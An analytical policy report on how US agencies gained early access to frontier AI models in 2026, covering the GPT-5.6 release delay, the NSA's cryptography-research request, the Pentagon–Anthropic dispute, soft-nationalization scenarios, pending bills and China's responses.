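OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The administration reportedly also wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump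 administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

On June 26, about 20 government-approved companies got access to the models. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the public got access the next day. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted."

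Early visibility is a more plausible cause of this slowdown than of any other that year. Officials saw the model, worried about it and asked for a delay. It is fairly clear that OpenAI would otherwise have launched the model openly that day, because Altman said in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress that this had been the plan.

The effect of the delay is harder to determine. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). OpenAI had already concluded that Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, fell short of the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete one. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best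 tools from cyber defenders and others, and said it should not become the long-term default.

The delay didn't calm the competition between labs. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) predicted that the launch would intensify it, because Fable 5 had returned only days earlier. From June 26 to July 1, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest flagship was generally available, so the two labs were briefly held to roughly the same pace. But this was a coincidence, and it affected only their customers.

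### The request to pause cryptography research

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that, with unreleased models, they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

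The public heard on December 2, when three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The government urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers.

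The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but adds that it is "unclear if all did". One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

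In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced no pause. They said that they had promptly reported the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They used the present tense to describe their testing of models' cryptographic abilities, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

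These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The labs may have stopped looking for new attacks while still testing what their models can do, or they may have moved the work to a small team, which would fit the restricted access. They may also have refused to pause. An agency can ask for a pause in one subject and still truthfully say it isn't slowing AI as a whole. But outsiders can't tell whether any researcher stopped working.

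The labs' secrecy about their methods doesn't settle the matter either, because they might have kept them secret even if the NSA had asked for nothing. In July, Anthropic had published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. But neither affected any system in use, whereas the later discoveries concern cryptography that protects the internet.

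Defensive work clearly sped up. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The NSA urged organizations to replace the affected encryption, even though, as a code-breaking agency, it had a reason to keep the weaknesses quiet. This is evidence against the view that an intelligence agency will treat every new capability mainly as a weapon. Foreign governments can follow the same advice, though the NSA may still be able to exploit the weaknesses until they do.

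This episode is the closest to the example of the self-directed research model, because labs told agencies about an ability of unreleased models, and the agencies reacted to the research rather than to a launch. But code-breaking is the NSA's own work, so its staff could see at once why the news mattered. They might be slower to see the danger in a model that is good at AI research. A pause in cryptography research also does not stop training, and the next models will probably be better at the underlying mathematics even if no one tests them on encryption.

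### Unnamed models and the Super Intelligence Force

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". If so, officials have been more willing to stop models than the White House admitted in July, when it said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". But VandeHei doesn't name the models, say when this happened, or explain what the labs did with the rejected ones. If the models include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, the report may add little to what was already known.

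President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4 (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026) and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the agency. People who fear militarization have reason to dislike the appointment. But the force's best-known work so far was negotiating the labs' December deadlines for safety monitoring and audits, which points weakly towards restraint, although none of these measures limits training.

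After the labs' statement on cryptography, Clayton called cooperation between companies and the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security". Someone who wants the US to win the AI race would agree, and so might someone who wants officials to know enough to slow the labs down. The force gives an intelligence chief a strong position to pursue either goal.

### Releases waited while training continued

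Officials held something back in most of these episodes, usually access to finished models. Many critics of early visibility would have predicted less restraint. The cryptography request went further, but it concerned only one line of research. None of these accounts describes an agency delaying the training of a stronger model.

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Delaying a launch for 13 days while training and research continue probably postpones them even less. A launch delay can still be worthwhile because it reduces misuse by giving defenders time to fix their software before attackers have the model, but it doesn't slow the race.

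A delayed release might slow training by reducing a lab's income. But according to Wingrove and Metz, Anthropic's latest valuation was above $900 billion when Fable 5 went offline, so a company in its position could probably have raised money for its next training run despite 19 days of lost sales.

There is even less evidence that agencies sped up AI development. The NSA gained a hacking tool, and worries about China shortened a review, but these accounts don't describe officials giving a lab priority for chips or asking for the next model sooner.

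### Whether early visibility was the cause

Even the slowdowns are hard to credit to early visibility. In April, Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, so officials would have known about it without a private briefing. Amazon's tip led to the June controls. The Brennan Center notes that those controls also raised questions about whether Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon played a part. Allies of the administration deny that it did.

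Even in the GPT-5.6 case, the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market just two weeks before OpenAI agreed to wait. The Center for American Progress regards those controls as an implicit threat to every lab. But a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the controls. Officials may have asked for the delay because of what they saw, and OpenAI may have agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic. If so, early visibility would have achieved less without the threat.

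Slowdowns are also easier to notice than efforts to speed up development. When a lab delays a launch, customers complain and reporters ask why. If an agency asked a lab for a better hacking model, or promised it chips and electricity, both sides would probably keep that secret. Some slowdowns may be secret too, as VandeHei suggests, but labs have more reason to leak those.

To show that telling agencies early changed a lab's pace, a researcher would need to know when an agency first learned of each model, what it asked the lab to do, and whether the lab then changed its plans for training the next one. The researcher would also need to know how training plans changed at labs that told agencies nothing. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because officials are most eager to see models from the labs already moving fastest.

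## Whether seeing a lab's models leads to controlling the lab

An official who learns that a model is dangerous will usually want some say over what happens to it. Advocates of restraint count on this, because officials who only watch can't slow AI development. Opponents fear that the same officials will later choose the lab's customers and direct its research. The two sides disagree about how much control officials would take, and whether any rules could limit an agency to observing.

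### From reporting to ownership

An essay from June 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, describes how the United States might move from watching labs to running them. Its author expects a gradual escalation:

1. Visibility: labs report on their models, computing clusters and incidents, let officials test models, and meet security requirements.
2. Conditional permission: officials gain access to training runs and a say over risky releases, and restrict who may use a model or obtain its weights.
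3. Operational integration: labs do classified development in secure facilities and come to depend on defense and intelligence contracts, while the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.
4. Formal nationalization, which becomes a serious option only if the earlier steps disappoint the government or a crisis occurs.

The author thinks soft nationalization is "already underway" but formal nationalization is not close. A takeover would raise questions about compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. Labs are more likely to come to resemble defense contractors, which are privately owned but have security clearances, reporting duties and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis.

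According to the essay, four kinds of event could push Washington toward operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if the lab itself says that a general release would be unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a training run, a jump in capability or a deployment, or can't evaluate it independently.
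- The military comes to depend on frontier models, and so demands guaranteed access and the right to override the developer.
- A foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, seems to threaten the American advantage.

Late discovery is on this list, which favors early notice. Suppose the managers with the self-directed research model say nothing and the NSA learns about it from a leak six months later. Officials would then have a good reason to stop taking the lab's word and put their own people inside. But if the managers briefed the NSA now, they would be reporting that a model had crossed a threshold in autonomous research, which is also on the list. Silence would help them stay independent only if they could keep the secret, and then nobody outside the lab could help if the model proved dangerous.

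The American record only partly fits the essay's forecast. Its author thinks President Biden's 2023 order, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report to the government, established the principle that the state may look inside frontier labs. But President Trump rescinded the order 15 months later, so the government's visibility can also shrink. CAISI's testing also did not lead to the export controls of June 2026, which followed a tip from Amazon.

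### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of the US government trying to overrule a frontier lab. Anthropic had already put its Claude models on classified networks. It was willing to support lawful national security work, except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government rejected any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

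Courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic can therefore win one case and still be designated a supply-chain risk under the other law.

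The appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every lab that hosts and updates its own closed models can influence them, whether or not it objects to particular uses.

This dispute is weak evidence that early visibility leads to control, because it started with a sale. The Pentagon was a customer that wanted to use Claude without limits, and the dispute began before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the June order set up any review. The dispute fits the essay's prediction about military dependence much better. Operational integration also came before conditional permission in this case, so a lab that sells to the military can skip a stage.

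In June the government turned its position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the termination rule as largely a response to the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic.

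Under the memorandum, seeing a lab's models could plausibly lead to controlling the lab. A lab lets an agency test a model, the testers find it useful, and their colleagues start using it in operations. Once those colleagues depend on it, the agency has instructions to make sure the lab can't switch it off. A lab that only submits a model for testing can still switch it off, so the lab's independence depends on whether the agency keeps testing separate from operations. Operational work can begin soon after a model is announced, as when Anthropic engineers reportedly adapted Mythos inside the NSA.

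The same document gives the government a way to avoid taking over a lab. It criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and directs agencies to buy the newest models from several companies. An agency with three suppliers can replace one that refuses a task, as the Pentagon could when OpenAI signed an agreement with it. Having several suppliers weakens each lab's bargaining position but gives the government less reason to own any of them.

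### Shares in labs, and a bill that mentions nationalization

In early June, President Trump expressed interest in the government taking equity stakes in leading AI labs, according to The Cairo Review. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, so the idea has a recent precedent. A minority stake would not let officials run a lab, but it would give the government a financial interest in the lab's growth while officials were deciding whether the lab's next model was safe to release.

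The essay also cites a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The same phrase appears in a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. That bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

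The testing program would also have to draw up options for government oversight, including nationalization, if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett's employer, wrote in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that it welcomed the bill's mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators took superintelligence seriously.

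No other proposal links testing a lab's models so directly to taking over the lab, since the same office would test the models and help plan for takeovers. But the bill calls only for options. The Cairo Review article interprets the phrase as early contingency planning, which seems right.

### Whether voluntary review has become licensing

Critics on the left and right think the government already licenses frontier models. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on June 26, the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6. Its author had argued when Trump signed the June order that it created a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime, and took the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. *What Should Be Done* mainly objected that nobody knew what a lab had to do to get approval. Even the administration did not seem to know which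 safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

Members of Congress didn't know either. A bipartisan House group asked the Commerce Department for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the June export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo). In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration about its opaque standards for judging models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, so even the committee best placed to know may not have had a full explanation.

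The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. It worries most about favoritism. A president could secretly give his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor his family had invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but the order has no criteria for choosing "trusted partners" that would rule them out.

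Others accept the order's statement that it does not create mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praises the order for rejecting licenses but warns that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later".

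The Just Security article explains how a voluntary system could still control the market. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, so the government and a lab could agree never to release it more widely. Large labs might welcome this state control, partly because they would help write the rules and smaller competitors would struggle to join.

Both sides are partly right. The order contains no power to block a model, but the Commerce Department did not need that power to impose export controls. Officials who see a model early can better judge when to use such powers. Labs now bear some of the burden of licensing without its usual protections, such as published requirements, a deadline and a right of appeal. Because OpenAI agreed to wait, nobody knows what the government would have done if the company had refused.

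### Terms that might keep seeing and controlling apart

A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that because the NSA both helps set the benchmarks and judges models against them, no outsider can catch its mistakes. The NSA might delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The memo would have federally funded research centers run the tests, for roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, but the NSA's director would still decide. The Defense Department sponsors all the centers the memo names, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so the plan would check the NSA's measurements while keeping the work inside the defense establishment.

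Having CAISI run the tests would separate them more clearly from the NSA's hackers. But Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that CAISI is too close to the labs to be independent, because it relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls. A civilian tester therefore protects better against an agency using a model than against the government controlling it.

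**Limits on use.** An agreement could bar an agency from using test access in operations, keep the model on the lab's own servers, and give the lab a record of what testers did with it. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether it contains such limits or, as Conner adds, whether it prevents the government from sharing models with foreign governments. Limits would also be hard to enforce, because the order, as published in the Federal Register, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A lab that caught an agency breaking the terms would need a contract to sue under, or would have to withdraw the model. NSPM-11 tells agencies to take away a lab's power to withdraw a model once their staff depend on it.

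**Published criteria.** The federation's memo suggests that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, publish the qualifications for trusted partners after taking public comments. It cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an industry partnership that began in 2021 without clear membership rules. CISA's own advisers later told the agency to clarify them. Officials have better reasons to keep the benchmarks secret than the qualifications, since labs could train models to do well or badly on tests they had seen. They could still publish what kinds of ability count, how long a review may take and who decides.

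Court review is slow compared with AI releases. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in February, and the rulings came in August and September. The GPT-5.6 delay lasted 13 days, so a lawsuit would probably have achieved nothing before the delay ended. A lab that agrees to a request also has little to challenge in court. A right to sue matters more against restrictions that last for months.

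Requiring officials to go to court before blocking a model would protect labs better but make a dangerous model harder to stop. According to The Next Web, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The Center for American Progress proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, with judicial review. Officials could then act within hours and defend the decision in court afterwards.

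**Notice to Congress.** The center also wants mandatory disclosure and suggests that Congress be able to override restrictions. Much of the reporting now stays inside the executive branch. For example, an agency that grants a company a waiver under NSPM-11 must tell two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require it to tell Congress. Classified notice to the intelligence committees would reveal little to competitors or foreign spies, and would let someone outside the administration ask whether the NSA was using a model it had received for testing.

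### How the three bills differ

Congress is considering three major bills on frontier AI, none of them yet law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would give the state formal control over some releases, but through a civilian department.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
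|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Withhold the approval that a developer needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside labs | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

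The FRONTIER Act comes closest to combining wide visibility with narrow control. The first version, from July, required labs to report serious incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that labs had to report most kinds of incident even if no harm had occurred, but that the government could act only on large events. The commerce secretary could still issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict models, even those a lab used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. An earlier bill by the same sponsors relied on state or federal attorneys general to ask a court to block deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

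The July version was fairly strong on published criteria. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new under secretary would make rules by notice and comment, which means publishing a draft and considering the public's replies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would report to Congress every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the labs, but that report would not cover what security agencies did with models.

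Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create outright licensing, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. A lab would mainly gain a legal process in place of phone calls from the White House, but it would lose the option to refuse, which the June order preserves at least formally.

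The SAFE AI Act would give the government the closest view of labs and the most control over them. Evaluators would test models before labs deployed them, even internally, so they would see the self-directed research model. CAISI could require human oversight and limit how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors promise "due process" and emergency powers only for a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). How well this protects labs will depend on who decides that a danger is immediate and how soon a judge can overrule that decision. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

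Hashim and colleagues don't mention a ban on operational use in any of the bills. Having private verifiers or the Commerce Department test the models would at least keep the testing away from the NSA's hackers. But an evaluator inside a lab would learn things that the NSA would like to know, and a law would need to specify what the evaluator may pass on. Agencies could still buy the same models under NSPM-11.

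### Would soft nationalization slow development or speed it up?

Conditional permission would mostly slow labs down. A lab that doesn't know what officials will demand can't plan a launch, and one that must wait earns less from each model before a competitor overtakes it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The Cairo Review article similarly predicts that unpredictable American controls will make open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. American labs might then slow down while Chinese labs gain money and users.

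Operational integration could also slow labs if secrecy and clearance requirements drive researchers away. The essay makes this point about China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind despite privileged access to the state's computing power. Researchers at American labs might be quicker to leave, since they could work for many other employers and many are foreign nationals who could not easily get a clearance.

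But integration also helps labs go faster and puts pressure on them to do so. According to the essay, labs need the government's support for chips, power and permits. NSPM-11 orders a plan for high-security advanced computing facilities and tells agencies to close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what their own staff can use. An agency with those instructions will want each new model as soon as it exists. If the government also owned shares in a lab, a pause would cost the Treasury money, and officials who proposed one would have to explain the loss.

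If the June order and NSPM-11 both work as written, the public will wait longer for new models, while security agencies will get them "without delay". Neither document gives labs a reason to train the next model more slowly.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that would directly limit how fast labs develop new capabilities. A regulator could use that power more easily if it didn't need the models itself. The NSA is in a worse position to ask a lab to slow down, because its own hackers may be waiting for the next model.

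## How China reads closer ties between US labs and agencies

The fear that telling agencies early about frontier AI will speed up the race between states depends on a guess that China's government would notice US labs and agencies growing closer and respond by pushing Chinese labs harder. Since April 2026, Chinese officials have reportedly worried about Mythos, discussed tighter control over Chinese models, and begun talks on AI with the United States. But officials, scholars and companies in China have different concerns, and most reports about the officials rely on anonymous sources.

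### What officials are said to fear

In August, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw Mythos and other American frontier models as potential offensive weapons. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, which relays the report, says they also asked why Anthropic would not let China use its models for normal purposes. These complaints are about what the models can do and who may have them. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, a longer account of the same report, mentions no objection to US agencies testing models before release.

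The officials were also drafting countermeasures, such as sanctioning American AI companies or putting them on a restricted-entity list, in case the US government acted first. Anthropic would lose little, since it does not operate in China. The threat may have had more to do with a trade dispute than with the NSA. A month earlier, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model said to rival the best American ones, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested sanctions on developers who stole intellectual property. China's Commerce Ministry had responded by promising "all necessary measures".

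A later post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, criticized the US government for doing too little. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that the post said Washington should be guarding security boundaries around AI but has "repeatedly retreated". The post also called American "control" an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by US companies. State media had a reason to take a tough line just before negotiations, so the post may not reflect what officials believe. Still, the reported passages attack Anthropic's influence, even though the post could have attacked the NSA's role in reviewing models instead.

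### What analysts conclude

Chinese analysts appear to pay more attention to the NSA. According to the Cairo Review essay, they see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the placement of Anthropic engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values or safety commitments get in the way once AI becomes a core strategic capability. The essay doesn't name these analysts, so it is hard to tell how common the view is or whether officials share it.

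Its author thinks that many in Beijing may already have assumed that American labs and the state were closely tied. A former NSA director had joined OpenAI's board, and lab executives had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, which Chinese readers could take as a sign of what the US government intended. If that assumption is widespread, Beijing learned little new from the June order giving the NSA a formal role.

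Some scholars were more hopeful, at least early on. Ten days after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) wrote that the meeting had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. But the assessment repeats the Chinese government's slogan for the relationship, "strategic stability", and appeared before the news about the engineers.

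### What Chinese companies claim

In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model that matched Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expected such a model by February 2027. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just impressed American developers by matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, and that David Sacks put the US lead at six to nine months.

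Tang has a product to sell, and his forecast does not show that a US agency's actions made Z.ai speed up. Chinese labs would want to match the best American model even if the NSA had never been involved with it. They also may not be able to work much faster. An American AI executive told Axios that China lacked the most advanced chips and enough data to compete at the frontier.

If either forecast is roughly right, though, Chinese officials will soon have to decide what to do with a Mythos of their own.

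### What the Chinese state has done since April

In late May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*).

In June, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to three people who spoke to Reuters (Knobloch, *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*). The proposal covered open and closed models, including some not yet released (Nusca, 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*). Officials later considered letting foreigners use the best models online but not download their weights, and restricting the transfer of training data abroad. TechRepublic's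 *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* described these ideas as still under review.

The consultancy Trivium China interpreted the June meetings as Beijing imitating Washington. It wrote in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) that China knew Washington was working with labs to control the release of tools like Mythos, and that "Beijing wants a similar function." This is an informed guess, which Trivium China described as what was "probably going on".

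None of these measures would make a Chinese lab train its next model sooner. Travel limits might slow research a little by cutting staff off from colleagues abroad. Limits on downloads would reduce the influence China gains from free models, and Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* noted that such limits could undermine China's appeal to lower-income countries. As in the United States, the controls under discussion mainly restrict who may use a finished model.

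The state is also paying for more computing power. The Cairo Review essay describes official pressure on state-owned companies to invest in it, and plans for the government to buy computing services. This could speed up Chinese labs, but it is part of a broad industrial policy, and the essay doesn't connect it to Mythos or the NSA.

### How much Chinese agencies can already see

The essay calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials influence private labs through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, government contracts and the allocation of computing power. These tools mean they rarely need to take over a company. The author concludes that China started with stronger supervision, and that the United States is building its own under pressure.

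Labs in China also have strong reasons to tell officials what is coming. ChinaTalk suggests that developers talk to regulators regularly and informally, and would probably seek approval before releasing a dangerous model, for fear of a crackdown. A ChinaTalk podcast discussed why releasing a frontier model without warning would be a very bold step for a lab.

But officials who can look inside a lab may still not know what its models can do. One of the ChinaTalk writers notes that the government doesn't seem to check new models for hacking or biological capabilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and Moonshot released its powerful open model Kimi K3, apparently without close scrutiny. Another writer points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. Chinese officials can probably demand more from their labs than American officials can, yet they may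 know less about the dangers than CAISI does.

This could change quickly. The four writers considered what would happen when a Chinese lab built a model as capable as Mythos:

- a normal release with little state involvement;
- a staged release, in which ministries and large companies get the model first, as selected organizations did with Mythos; or
- a secret model that only the lab and the government can use.

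Three of them gave the staged release their highest probability, from 45% to 65%, though one thought a normal release equally likely. The fourth thought secrecy most likely, at 45%, partly because a government can hide a model more easily than it once hid factories and mines. These are guesses by informed outsiders, but they suggest that Chinese agencies will probably seek early access whatever the United States does. In the staged scenario, China's civilian spy agency searches the model for ways to attack foreign networks while the ministries repair their own.

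### Misreading, and reading correctly

The Cairo Review essay argues that the biggest danger is that each side mistakes the other's oversight of its labs for militarization. Chinese analysts see American engineers at the NSA, and American analysts consider Chinese labs effectively nationalized.

The essay lists what might lead Beijing to take firmer control of its labs, including evidence that American labs have crossed a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's. The author would expect officials to begin with steps such as mandatory government access and limits on foreign use, and Chinese officials were discussing such limits that same month. Those discussions fit the theory, but they could also have a simpler explanation, since any government would want to keep a powerful hacking tool away from foreigners.

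Some of the suspicion also seems accurate, given the NSA's reported work on offensive uses of Mythos. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reported that Anthropic accused Beijing in November 2025 of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. It also argued that neither country could easily call for restraint while both were testing how well frontier models attack networks.

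The essay says both readings may be true but incomplete. It finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved with China's military, whereas American labs openly work with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. On that evidence, the exaggeration is greater among American analysts. Better communication could correct it, but would not reassure a Chinese official who fears that the NSA will use Mythos against Chinese networks, because that fear may be justified.

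### Alarm that led to talks

Mythos also gave both governments a reason to talk. Before the May summit, two US officials said Trump would put AI at the forefront of his talks with Xi, which Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* called a first. The Cairo Review essay says a dialogue on frontier models was under consideration "primarily because of Mythos". American alarm seems to have contributed at least as much to the initiative as Chinese alarm did. Neither government's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

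China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a regular dialogue, with the next session due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

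ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, who led the American preparations, expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". If that exchange happens, the two governments will be using early visibility much as Barnett hopes.

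When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

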